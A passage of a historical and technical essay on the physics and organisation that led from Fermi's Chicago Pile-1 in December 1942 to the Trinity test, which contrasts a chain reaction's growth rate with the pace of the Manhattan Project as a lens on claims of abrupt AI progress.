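# From Chicago Pile-1 to the Trinity test: what the 31 months show about growth from a small working system to a large one

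## The two dates, the physics they share, and two meanings of "quickly"

Chicago Pile-1 was the first nuclear reactor. A team under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built it from graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago and started it on 2 December 1942. It gave off about half a watt, barely enough to light a small bulb. The pile was part of the wartime Manhattan Project, which set off the first nuclear explosion 957 days later, on 16 July 1945. That test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert.

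Those thirty-one months are often cited in debates about other technologies. Some people who expect artificial intelligence or quantum computing to advance abruptly use them as an example of a weak demonstration that came less than three years before an enormously powerful result. Others have in mind the pile itself, where a process sustained by its own output was controllable below a threshold and could run away above it. The physics of the two devices explains why these are separate lessons.

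### Fission, the multiplication factor and the pile

A uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes it. According to Reed's survey of wartime reactors, *Piles of piles* (2020), one fission releases millions of times as much energy as any chemical reaction. Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction.

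Whether the chain grows or dies depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1, the system is subcritical and the reaction fades. At exactly 1 it is critical and the reaction holds steady, and above 1 it is supercritical and the reaction grows. Reaching k = 1 is hard even though each fission releases more than two neutrons, because a neutron can escape through the surface, be absorbed by an impurity, or enter a uranium nucleus without splitting it. Builders reduce escapes by making the system larger, since volume grows faster than surface area, and they limit losses to impurities by using very pure materials.

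The losses inside the uranium are harder to avoid. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons. Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million metres a second, and at such speeds the uranium-238 captures too many of them to allow a chain reaction. At a couple of thousand metres a second, a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times as likely to split as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture the neutron, as Reed explains, which is enough to outweigh the roughly 140-to-1 majority of uranium-238. Natural uranium can therefore sustain a chain reaction if the neutrons are slowed down. This is done by spreading lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing many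 of them. Fermi's pile was a stack of uranium lumps and moderator.

Chicago Pile-1 only just passed the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's report on the experiment, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives k as about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips out. In a pile of unlimited size, the same materials would have had a k of about 1.054. Almost all of the surplus above 1 was lost to neutrons escaping from the pile, which the builders had stopped about one layer past the critical size.

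Uranium-238 makes a pile harder to build, but it also made piles worth building because it can be turned into plutonium. When a nucleus of uranium-238 captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 splits as readily as uranium-235 does. It is also easier to isolate. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it chemically from the spent uranium, whereas the two isotopes of uranium behave alike in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in weight. A large enough pile can therefore produce material for a bomb, and the Trinity device used plutonium from such piles.

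### The growth law in three cases

Suppose that a system contains N neutrons and that l seconds pass, on average, between one generation of neutrons and the next. Over one generation the number changes by (k − 1)N, so it changes at a rate of (k − 1)N/l per second. Starting from N0 neutrons, the number after t seconds is

N(t) = N0 · exp((k − 1)t / l)

and it doubles every 0.693 · l/(k − 1) seconds. Two things therefore set the pace: the surplus, k − 1, and the time between generations, l.

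For Chicago Pile-1 the surplus was 0.0006. In a graphite pile a neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down, diffuse through the graphite and split another nucleus, but l is much longer because a few neutrons arrive late. More than 99 per cent are prompt, meaning they come out at the moment of fission. The rest, the delayed neutrons, come from fragments of the split nucleus as these decay. The reactor-training text *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* sorts those of uranium-235 into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds, which together make up 0.65 per cent of all the neutrons. Weighting each group's average delay by its share of all the neutrons and adding the results gives 0.084 seconds. Adding the prompt thousandth of a second brings l to about 0.085 seconds. The prompt time hardly affects this average. In an example in *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*,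 prompt generations last only 50 millionths of a second, and the average is still about 0.08 seconds.

With these values the pile should have doubled its output every 98 seconds. Fermi reported a doubling roughly every minute. He also gave a "relaxation time", the time in which the intensity grows 2.7-fold, of about two minutes, which corresponds to a doubling every 83 seconds. The simple law is accurate enough for our purpose, although using a single average for l gives too much weight to the neutrons with the longest delays. Treating the six groups separately gives a doubling time of about 76 seconds, between Fermi's two rounded figures.

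If fission released every neutron at once, the same pile, with l at 0.001 seconds and k still at 1.0006, would double its output in 1.2 seconds. In the minute that the real pile needed for one doubling, it would double about fifty times and multiply its output by a factor of several quadrillion, if it lasted that long. No operator could have controlled it by hand. The real pile was easy to control. With a control strip one centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, and Fermi could keep the power level steady by moving the strip a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to offset changes in atmospheric pressure.

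Delayed neutrons slow a reaction only while it depends on them to keep going. Once k exceeds 1 by more than their share of the neutrons from fission, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone, and the system is prompt critical. For uranium-235, this happens at a k of about 1.0065. The pace of growth then jumps, because it is set by the prompt neutrons instead of the delayed ones. Chicago Pile-1 used less than a tenth of the margin between a k of 1 and prompt critical.

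A bomb has no moderator, so its neutrons are still fast when they cause the next fission. In nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, a generation lasts about 10 nanoseconds (ten billionths of a second), and k is near 2 if few neutrons escape. With k this large, counting doublings is simpler than using the exponential formula. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 2.56 × 10^24 nuclei, and 81 doublings of a single neutron give 2.4 × 10^24. At 10 nanoseconds each, those doublings take 0.8 microseconds. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber and Condon, 1943), the lecture notes that introduced new arrivals to the bomb project, gave about 80 generations but put the number of nuclei some twenty times too high. Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017) corrects this error, which barely affects the number of generations because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of nuclei.

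In practice no core fissions so completely, because it heats up, expands and lets neutrons escape. According to Reed (2017), *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, a core of two critical masses (twice the least amount that can sustain a chain reaction) needs to expand by only about a centimetre for the reaction to stop. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima fissioned about 2 per cent of its uranium. It still released so much energy because of the last few doublings. Reed estimates that 66 generations from a single neutron yield less energy than one ton of TNT. Fifteen more generations, lasting 150 nanoseconds in total, would multiply that about 33,000-fold, to nearly 20,000 tons.

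### Why a pile cannot detonate

Even without Fermi's cadmium strips, the Chicago pile could not have exploded as the Trinity bomb did, because it ran on slowed neutrons. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had explained why slow neutrons would make a weak bomb almost three years before the pile ran, in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). They considered a bomb in which hydrogen slows the neutrons, so that each one spends about a ten-thousandth of a second before it hits a uranium nucleus. By the time the material reached a few thousand degrees, it would burst its container, and within another ten-thousandth of a second it would have spread far enough to end the reaction. The energy released would be only a few times what it takes to break the container, about as much as ordinary explosives release. For fast neutrons in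 uranium-235, they estimated a growth time of four billionths of a second, some 25,000 times shorter, so a large part of the energy would be released before the material had time to move.

The memorandum also seriously underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235, putting it at 600 grams when the true figure for a bare sphere is about 52 kilograms. The error came from overestimating how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and it does not affect the comparison of speeds. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) likewise describes the analysis as fundamentally sound despite this error.

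Graphite slows neutrons less efficiently than hydrogen, so a graphite pile is slower still. Fermi's figures give a rough upper bound on how fast his pile's output could have grown. If his team had kept adding layers without limit and then pulled out every strip, k would have approached 1.054, far beyond prompt critical, and the output would have doubled about every 15 milliseconds. That would be disastrous for anyone nearby, but it is more than a million times slower than a bomb. Debris moving at only 100 metres a second would travel a metre and a half in one doubling.

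The chain reaction also stops once the uranium and graphite separate. Serber and Condon worked out why ordinary uranium cannot sustain one by itself. Only about three quarters of fission neutrons are fast enough to split uranium-238, and only about a quarter of those cause a fission before collisions slow them too far. With 2.2 neutrons per fission, the uranium-238 contributes a k of about 0.4, and uranium-235 is far too scarce to supply the missing 0.6. So a pile pushed past prompt critical destroys the arrangement its reaction depends on. It may melt, burst or catch fire, as the graphite-moderated reactor at Chernobyl did in 1986 after a runaway surge in power. It may also spread radioactive material over a wide area, but it cannot release energy on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

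Prompt criticality is thus necessary for a bomb but not sufficient, as an experiment at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, showed directly. *Experiments with the Dragon Machine* (Malenfant, 2005) collects the records of a device that Frisch's group ran in early 1945. The group dropped a slug of enriched uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly of the same material, so that the whole was prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second before the slug fell clear. In that time the neutrons multiplied up to a trillionfold, or forty doublings. One burst reached a peak of 20,000 kilowatts and warmed the material by six degrees Celsius. This was the first chain reaction to run on prompt neutrons alone, more than two years after Chicago Pile-1 and months before Trinity.

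The pile of December 1942 had therefore not demonstrated the process a bomb relies on. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history, in April 1943 nobody had yet measured how many neutrons are released when a fast neutron causes a fission, and the time between fast fissions might still have turned out longer than the designers assumed. The physicists thought a bomb was extremely unlikely to fail for either reason, but they based this on theory. They also could not test a small bomb first because, as *Chapter XII. The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, from the US government's 1945 report on the project, points out, no explosion occurs below the critical mass. The designers therefore had to extrapolate from experiments on minute quantities of material.

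### Speed of reaction and speed of programme

The true large-scale descendants of Chicago Pile-1 were the plutonium-producing piles at Hanford in Washington State, which also used natural uranium in graphite. Hayes (2017), in *Applications of Nuclear Physics*, dates the first of them to September 1944. Its design power was 250 megawatts, which is 500 million times Chicago Pile-1's initial half watt, or 29 doublings. At the rate Fermi observed, one doubling a minute, a chain reaction could in principle grow that much in half an hour, but the programme took almost twenty-two months to get from Chicago Pile-1 to the first Hanford pile.

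The difference had little to do with k. Chicago Pile-1 had no cooling system or radiation shield. On 12 December 1942 Fermi ran it at about 200 watts and no higher, because he had to keep the radiation outside the building well below the level then thought tolerable. Running it for longer would not have helped either. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If each fission in a pile leads to roughly one new plutonium atom, the pile would have taken about thirty million years to produce that much at half a watt. A useful pile needed cooling, heavy shielding, a much larger supply of pure uranium, and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, all of which people had to design and build at human speed.

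"Quickly" can therefore mean two things when someone appeals to this history. The first is that a device with a self-amplifying process can, past a threshold, change state within minutes, seconds or less. For neutrons, this follows from the growth law, which also gives the conditions under which it holds. The second is that an organisation can go from a working demonstration to full scale in a few years, which doesn't follow from any value of k or l. A reaction that doubles every minute may stay in a laboratory for decades if nobody pays for the larger machine. A technology may also spread in a few years without any runaway process, if enough people pay for it.

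The speed of the reaction and the speed of the programme are partly related. A demonstration can persuade sponsors to commit money, and the delayed neutrons that made the pile slow also made it safe enough to enlarge. But the share of delayed neutrons is set by nature, so it is the same in every country. If the speed of the reaction fixed the speed of the programme, every country that built a critical pile and wanted a bomb should have needed about the same time to get from the pile to the bomb.

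## 1939 to December 1942: the experimental piles and the first critical reactor

Over nearly four years, Fermi's group ran about forty experiments, measuring k as they worked towards a value of 1. By the time they built Chicago Pile-1, they could predict the k of its materials to within half a per cent.

### Water, graphite and lumps of uranium

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and the news reached New York just after Fermi had arrived to work at Columbia University. In the spring of 1939 Fermi and two students, Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein, put a glass bulb of uranium oxide into a tank of water with a neutron source. They found more neutrons in the tank with the uranium than without it, and estimated that each fission released about two. That summer Anderson, Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard put 52 cans, holding about 200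 kilograms of oxide in total, into a solution of manganese sulphate. The manganese served as the detector because it becomes radioactive when it captures neutrons. As Reed recounts, they concluded that a chain reaction was possible in a material that slowed neutrons without absorbing many, but they could not say whether water was suitable.

Water turned out to absorb too many neutrons to serve as the moderator. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a Nuclear Pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) describes the two choices that followed. Fermi and Szilard turned to graphite, a form of carbon, as the moderator. Fermi also decided to use natural uranium and cut every avoidable loss of neutrons, leaving others to separate the uranium-235.

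The group then measured the losses one at a time. In September 1940 they reported using a column of graphite, three feet square and eight feet long, with no uranium in it, to measure how carbon slows and captures neutrons. By January 1941 they had rebuilt the column with a gap for a layer of uranium oxide, and they estimated that uranium gives off about 1.7 neutrons for each one it absorbs. The modern figure for slow neutrons is nearer 1.3. Uranium must absorb one of those to keep the reaction going, so only about 0.3 of a neutron was left to cover all other losses.

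One of the largest losses of neutrons was to uranium-238, which absorbs them very strongly at certain intermediate speeds. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the project, explains why using lumps of uranium reduces this loss. In an even mixture of uranium and graphite, a neutron slows only a little between encounters with uranium, so it is likely to meet uranium at one of those speeds. If the uranium is in lumps some distance apart, the neutron loses most of its speed in the graphite between them and usually reaches the next lump too slow for this kind of capture. A group at Princeton measured the effect by placing spheres of uranium and its oxide at different depths in a block of graphite. They found that part of the absorption depended on a sphere's surface and part on its mass, which made it possible to calculate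 how large the lumps should be.

Around July 1941 the Columbia group built its first full lattice, a graphite cube eight feet on a side with seven tons of uranium oxide in iron containers. In the autumn it built a somewhat larger one, from which Fermi reported a k of about 0.87. According to Smyth, physicists understood the general theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction almost completely by the end of 1941. They still lacked accurate constants and pure materials, and nobody could be certain that k would ever exceed 1.

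### Measuring the k of a pile too small to run

These lattices were too small to sustain a reaction, whatever their materials, because too many neutrons escaped through the sides. Fermi therefore devised what he called the exponential experiment, which uses a small pile to find the k that the same lattice would have if it were infinitely large, so that no neutrons escaped.

The experimenters put a neutron source near the bottom of a square column of graphite and uranium and measured the density of neutrons at several heights. Well away from the source the density falls exponentially, dropping to about 37 per cent of its value over some distance b. If k for the infinite lattice is exactly 1, fission replaces every neutron that the materials absorb, and the density falls only because of leakage. If k is above 1 the density falls more slowly than that, and if k is below 1 it falls faster. For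 a column of width a,

k = 1 + L² · (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where L, the migration length, reflects how far a neutron typically travels between its release and its absorption.

In an appendix to Fermi's report, the builders of Chicago Pile-1 calculated k for their eighteenth exponential pile. The pile had an effective width of 256.9 centimetres, so with a k of 1 the neutron density would have fallen to 37 per cent of its value every 57.8 centimetres. They measured 62.7 centimetres, which gives a k of 1.032 with L² at 712 square centimetres. The column itself was far from critical because, by the same theory, about a fifth of the neutrons in a column of that size escape. That leaves an effective k of roughly 0.8, so the reaction would have died out as soon as someone removed the source.

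The method depended on the extrapolation being sound, and the group tested this by building pile 11 with about twice the volume of pile 10. They calculated almost the same k for the two piles, 1.012 and 1.014.

### From 0.87 to 1.04

The group built two of the 29 exponential piles at Columbia and the rest in Chicago. Fermi moved to Chicago in the spring of 1942 to join the plutonium project's research centre, which had the cover name Metallurgical Laboratory. The table shows the main steps, with the values for piles 18, 27 and 29 from Fermi's report and the others from Reed's survey.

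| Exponential pile | Date | Materials | k for infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | autumn 1941 | commercial black oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| 2 | spring 1942 | pressed, dried lumps of oxide, no cans | 0.918 |
| 9 | July 1942 | highly purified black oxide | 1.004 |
| 10 | August 1942 | brown oxide in place of black | 1.014 |
| 18 | autumn 1942 | brown oxide, graphite from the Speer company | 1.032 |
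| 27 | autumn 1942 | the same, with purer graphite from National Carbon | 1.039 |
| 29 | November 1942 | uranium metal in the purest graphite | 1.07 |

The first gain came from removing materials that lowered k. The iron cans of pile 1 absorbed neutrons, and the group estimated the loss at a few per cent of k. For pile 2 they pressed the oxide into 2,160 solid lumps that needed no container, and heated the lumps to drive off moisture, because the hydrogen in water would also lower k. They later tested the effect of hydrogen by putting slabs of paraffin wax near the lumps of another pile, and k fell appreciably.

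Purer oxide raised k the most. Smyth reports that the commercial oxide contained 2 to 5 per cent of impurities. By May 1942 suppliers were delivering a grade with less than 1 per cent, including only a few parts per million of boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. With this grade, k rose to about 0.98. The Mallinckrodt company in St. Louis then began to purify the oxide with ether on an industrial scale. Pile 9, which used Mallinckrodt's oxide, was the first in which k exceeded 1. (Smyth gives 1.007 and Reed gives 1.004.) Fermi gave each impurity a "danger coefficient", a measure of how much it lowered k, to show engineers and suppliers which impurities mattered most.

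Switching from black to brown oxide raised k by another 0.01, because brown oxide presses into denser lumps and a hole of the same size holds more uranium. The group tested each batch of graphite in separate stacks without uranium, and the worst brand absorbed about 40 per cent more neutrons than the best lot. Replacing Speer graphite with National Carbon's raised k by 0.007. Uranium metal, which contains no oxygen and is about three times as dense as the pressed oxide, raised k by another 0.03. Reed gives a k of 1.09 for the metal lattice, but Fermi's report gives 1.07, and the measurements in that report support the lower figure.

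The group also tried lumps from under one kilogram to almost nine, spaced 8 or 12 inches apart, and found that about 8 inches was best. But most of the rise from 0.87 to 1.04 came from cleaner materials and very little from new ideas in physics. Smyth remarks that building a full pile straight away, to the best available design, would probably have been the quickest route to plutonium, but there was not enough material. At the end of 1941 the United States had a few grams of good uranium metal and a few pounds of impure powder. The laboratory ran the small experiments during the nearly nine months it took to get enough of everything.

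In July 1942 k passed 1, but at 1.004 the surplus was too small to be useful. The critical radius of a sphere is πL/√(k − 1). With an L of about 26 centimetres, that radius is 13 metres at a k of 1.004, 7 metres at 1.014, and 3.55 metres at 1.054, the value for the materials of Chicago Pile-1. The largest of these spheres would have needed about fifty times as much graphite and uranium as the smallest. Each further hundredth of k therefore saved hundreds of tons of material, and by November k was high enough for a critical pile to fit in a squash court.

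### Building Chicago Pile-1

Construction began on 16 November 1942. Two crews under Anderson and the Canadian physicist Walter Zinn worked twelve-hour shifts and normally laid two layers per shift. Accounts differ on how much material they used, but the builders' own inventory, in Fermi's report, lists 385.5 short tons of graphite (350 tonnes), 6.2 short tons of uranium metal and 40.3 short tons of uranium oxide. The crews stacked about 40,000 graphite bricks and set 19,480 lumps of uranium into holes drilled in some of them. Layers with uranium alternated with layers of solid graphite, so the lumps formed a cubic lattice with 8.25 inches (21 centimetres) between neighbours.

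The pile's shape and arrangement followed from the shortage of good material. A sphere loses the fewest neutrons for its volume, so the team planned one about 26 feet (8 metres) across, held up by a wooden frame. The harm done by an absorbing impurity rises with the square of the neutron density, which is highest in the middle, so they put the metal and the best graphite there and the poorer brands outside. Metal lumps of seven or eight pounds would have given a higher k than the six-pound lumps they used, but the scarce metal would then have filled a smaller part of the pile. They also hung a tent of balloon cloth around the structure. If k proved too low, they could seal the tent and pump out the air, whose nitrogen absorbs neutrons, to raise k by about 1 per cent, but they never needed to do this.

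Any one of the cadmium control strips was enough to hold the pile below critical. Ten slots ran through the graphite, and three of them held special rods. Two were safety rods, which weights could pull into the pile in about two seconds if the neutron count rose too high. The third was a motor-driven regulating rod, which took about twenty seconds to insert. Operators could also insert and withdraw strips by hand.

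### Predicting the critical layer

The team did not want the pile to become critical by accident while they were stacking bricks, so from the fifteenth layer to the last they kept a record that showed how far it was from criticality.

Uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck, so a pile always contains some neutrons and needed no separate source. While k is below 1, each of these neutrons starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting the first, which is ten at a k of 0.9 and a thousand at 0.999. This average grows without limit as the effective k nears 1. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading, A, was 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54.

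Fermi plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's radius and A is the count at its centre, because it falls to zero as the pile becomes critical and is easier to extrapolate than a number that rises to infinity. In a sphere whose materials have a k of exactly 1, A grows with the square of R, so R²/A stays constant. With better materials, R²/A falls as the pile grows. Since the unfinished pile was not a sphere, Fermi calculated an equivalent radius for each stage. The values of R²/A were 390 at layer 15, 229 at layer 29, 70 at layer 45, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56.

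The method also erred on the safe side. The plotted curve flattens slightly as it descends, so a line drawn through earlier points reaches zero too soon. A line through the values for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49, and one through the values for layers 45 and 51 reaches it at layer 54. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have taken precautions too early, and the forecasts became more accurate as the pile neared criticality. Well before layer 56, the team put cadmium strips into the pile, and from then on they removed them only once a day, to take measurements.

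By late November Fermi could predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. The crew finished layer 57, one more than necessary, on the night of 1 December. The pile was then about three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had required. The result also tested the exponential experiments on small piles. Fermi weighted their results by how much each type of lattice contributed to the full pile, and found that they had underestimated k by only 0.003 or 0.004. Those results implied a critical radius of about 3.67 metres, while the real pile had an effective radius of 3.55 metres.

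### Half a watt on 2 December, 200 watts on 12 December

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reconstructs the day from interviews with participants. About forty people gathered in the squash court. Three stood above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it if the rods failed, and another held an axe to cut the rope of a safety rod. Starting at 10:37, the physicist George Weil drew out the last control rod in steps, on Fermi's orders. After each step the count rose and then levelled off, as it must while k is below 1, and Fermi predicted each new level beforehand. Shortly after 11:35 a safety rod dropped in automatically because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

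In the afternoon Weil drew the rod out another foot, and the count did not level off. Fermi checked with a slide rule that it was rising at a constant rate and announced that the reaction was sustaining itself. The narrative in *The First Reactor* and the University of Chicago's *How the first chain reaction changed science* both give the time as 3:25 p.m., but a note in *The First Reactor* accepts Anderson's correction to 3:36, which is now the official time. The usual length given for the run, 28 minutes, fits 3:25 better, since the narrative in *The First Reactor* has the safety rod going back in at 3:53.

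The participants remembered Fermi ordering that rod in, but according to his own report, the automatic safety device stopped the reaction when the power reached about half a watt, or about 16 billion fissions a second. He calculated the power from the activity of the foils because so little heat was impossible to detect in so much graphite.

Ten days later the team ran the pile at about 200 watts for less than an hour. Beside it they measured a radiation exposure of 50 milliroentgens a minute. Laboratories of the time commonly allowed a worker 100 milliroentgens a day, which someone standing there would have received in two minutes.

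### What the pile could not do

Chicago Pile-1 had no shielding or cooling, so it could run only at very low power. At 200 watts, the power it reached on 12 December, the graphite would have taken about two weeks to warm by one degree Celsius, even if no heat had escaped. At 250 megawatts, the design power of the later production piles, the same graphite would have warmed by one degree every second, and the radiation would have been more than a million times as intense.

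The pile also made almost no plutonium. Producing one megawatt of heat for a day, or one megawatt-day, takes about 2.7 × 10^21 fissions. If each fission led to one new plutonium atom, that would yield 1.07 grams. Natural-uranium piles make somewhat less, and 0.9 grams per megawatt-day is a reasonable round figure. Reed's numbers for the production piles, 180 grams a day at 250 megawatts, give 0.72 grams per megawatt-day. In 1942 the Chicago physicists expected to need 500 to 1,500 megawatts to make a kilogram a day, or 0.67 to 2 grams per megawatt-day.

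At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, a pile running at 200 watts makes 0.18 milligrams a day. Making the 6 kilograms or so in a bomb would take about 91,000 years, or about 114,000 at the lower rate of the production piles. Smyth, who had a much vaguer idea of how much a bomb needed, estimated at least 70,000 years. If the pile had run continuously at half a watt until the team shut it down for dismantling on 28 February 1943, it would have made about 40 micrograms. By the end of 1942 physicists had already made more than ten times as much by using cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, to bombard uranium with neutrons for long periods.

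Chicago Pile-1 was therefore valuable only for what it proved. It showed that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and that the reaction was so easy to control that the team hardly used the automatic regulator they had built. It also confirmed that a column of graphite two and a half metres wide could be used to predict the k of a structure many times its volume, so designers could test a lattice for a much larger pile before building the pile.

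The first reactor gave much less help with the engineering. Smyth lists what was still undecided at the end of 1942: how to cool a large pile, how to load and unload its uranium through the shielding, and which chemical process would extract the plutonium. The laboratory's study of possible plants, dated 26 November, ranked helium first as a coolant, then water, then molten bismuth. The exponential piles had already tested how two of these would affect k. Paraffin inside the lumps, standing in for cooling water, had lowered k by 1.9 per cent, and bismuth by only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. A lattice of pure metal could keep k above 1 with either. But no experiment at half a watt could show how the materials would stand up to intense radiation, or how k would change as fission products built up in the uranium. Smyth calls the study's estimates of what the plants would cost and how long they would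 take "necessarily little better than rough guesses".

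## 1941 to early 1943: the industrial programme committed before the pile worked

The United States began planning for an atomic bomb more than a year before Chicago Pile-1 first ran on 2 December 1942. By that date the Army was in charge of the project, was buying land for factories in Tennessee, and had told the chemical company Du Pont to start work on a plutonium plant.

### The MAUD report and the third Academy report

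Britain produced the first detailed plan for a bomb. In 1940 it set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to study the kind of uranium-235 bomb that Frisch and Peierls had described. In July 1941 the committee recommended gaseous diffusion, which separates the isotopes by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. It estimated that a plant would cost about £5 million, then worth some $20 million, in a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces. It expected the plant to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month, and said the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee dismissed plutonium, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project*.

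When the MAUD report reached Washington, it gave Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed President Roosevelt's new Office of Scientific Research and Development, a specific plan from scientists he trusted. Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review uranium research, and its first two reports had already disappointed him. In May 1941 a committee under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton predicted a pile that could drive ships within three or four years, but no bomb before 1945. A second report in July promised no immediate applications. Bush described the MAUD plan to Roosevelt on 9 October, and the president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further approval.

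Compton's committee completed a third report, dated 6 November 1941. The report (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) concluded that bringing enough uranium-235 together quickly would cause an explosion of "superlatively destructive power", and that this was as sure as any untried prediction could be. It could only place the necessary mass between 2 and 100 kilograms, because nobody had a pure sample in which to measure how readily fast neutrons split the isotope. With every possible effort, bombs might be available in significant quantity in three or four years. The whole programme would cost about $80 million to $130 million, including $50 million to $100 million for the separation plant. As Reed points out, the United States bombed Hiroshima exactly three years and nine months after the report's date.

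Bush told Roosevelt in a covering letter, now in the National Security Archive, that the American estimates were more conservative than the British ones, perhaps because the committee included "some hard-headed engineers". He added that he was already forming a group of engineers to plan for production. Roosevelt returned the report with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the United States entered the war.

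Both reports proposed a uranium-235 bomb, which can be made without a reactor. The case that first won Roosevelt's support therefore did not depend on anyone building a working pile.

### Compton's timetable

Compton was the main advocate of plutonium. By May 1941 the Berkeley chemist Glenn Seaborg had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235, which gave the pile a military purpose. On 6 December Bush's administrators put Compton in charge of pile research. In a letter of 20 December he set three target dates, which Reed describes as "reasonably durable".

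| Step | Compton's target | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining chain reaction | 1 October 1942 | 2 December 1942, Chicago Pile-1 | 62 days |
| Pilot plant for plutonium | 1 October 1943 | 4 November 1943, pilot pile in Tennessee becomes critical | 34 days |
| Usable quantities of plutonium | 31 December 1944 | early February 1945, first Hanford plutonium reaches Los Alamos | about five weeks |

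The last row makes Compton's forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because the first shipment was far too small for a bomb. At the end of 1944 General Leslie Groves, by then head of the project, did not expect to have enough for a test bomb until early July 1945, according to his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. Compton's dates are still remarkably close, given that when he made the forecast the physicists had not yet reached a k of 1 and lacked the pure materials to do so.

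Compton had allowed 27 months between the first chain reaction and usable plutonium, and the project took 26, so the speed of the work after December 1942 was no surprise. Luck played some part in the accuracy of his forecast. Smyth describes the forecasts that officials exchanged a month after Compton's as "no more than guesses". Compton's dates were also targets, and the project spent heavily to meet them.

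### Decisions made before 2 December 1942

The Chicago laboratory had to prepare to use a chain reaction before it had achieved one. Smyth explains that it had to assume the pile would work and that chemists could extract the plutonium. It had an engineering group from March 1942, and in August Seaborg's team isolated a microscopic sample of pure plutonium. *Production Reactor (Pile) Design*, from OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, likewise describes the experimental pile and the plans for an industrial one as tasks the laboratory faced together from early 1942.

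Bush's committee also had to choose between the pile and three ways of separating uranium-235: gaseous diffusion, high-speed centrifuges, and an electromagnetic process. On 23 May 1942 it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible, because it could not identify a clear favourite and did not want to abandon the method that might turn out best. Bush arranged for the Army's Corps of Engineers to take over construction of the large plants. The Army would control about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget, and Bush's office about $30 million.

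The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, and on 17 September it gave command of the whole project to Groves, an engineer whose earlier work included the Pentagon. His predecessor had put off buying a site in Tennessee to study it further. Groves moved to obtain it within two days, and he secured a higher priority for materials. The site, later known as Oak Ridge, covered about 59,000 acres (240 square kilometres).

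On 12 November the committee that oversaw Groves cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and decided to take the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. The project's leaders had therefore chosen to build production piles four days before Fermi's crews began stacking Chicago Pile-1. Groves selected Los Alamos as the site for the bomb laboratory on 25 November, according to the chronology in *The Manhattan Project*.

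Groves still needed a company to build and run the plutonium plant, and had been trying to recruit Du Pont since September. Du Pont's managers pointed out that nobody knew whether the chain reaction would work, and thought that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible only under the best circumstances and unlikely even then. Groves nevertheless instructed the company to begin design and construction on 1 December, the day before the pile started. The two sides had not yet agreed on terms, partly because of liability for accidents, which Bush wanted the government to assume.

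The computer scientist Boaz Barak observes in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Windows on Theory, 2023) that the government authorised the project mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction. That is true of all the decisions up to 1 December 1942. But the government had not yet committed most of the money. By mid-December the Army's engineers had $85 million available for construction, about 4 per cent of the project's eventual cost, so Roosevelt could still have stopped the programme or cut it back fairly cheaply.

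### The Lewis committee, the start-up and Roosevelt's approval

In November Groves ordered two last checks. British scientists had raised doubts about whether a pile would yield plutonium, and he and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that it would. They relied on theory because the pile was not finished.

The second check was a review of the whole project by people with manufacturing experience. On 18 November Groves appointed a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other active members were three Du Pont men, Roger Williams, T. C. Gary and Crawford Greenewalt. Over two weeks they visited the laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley, then returned to Chicago.

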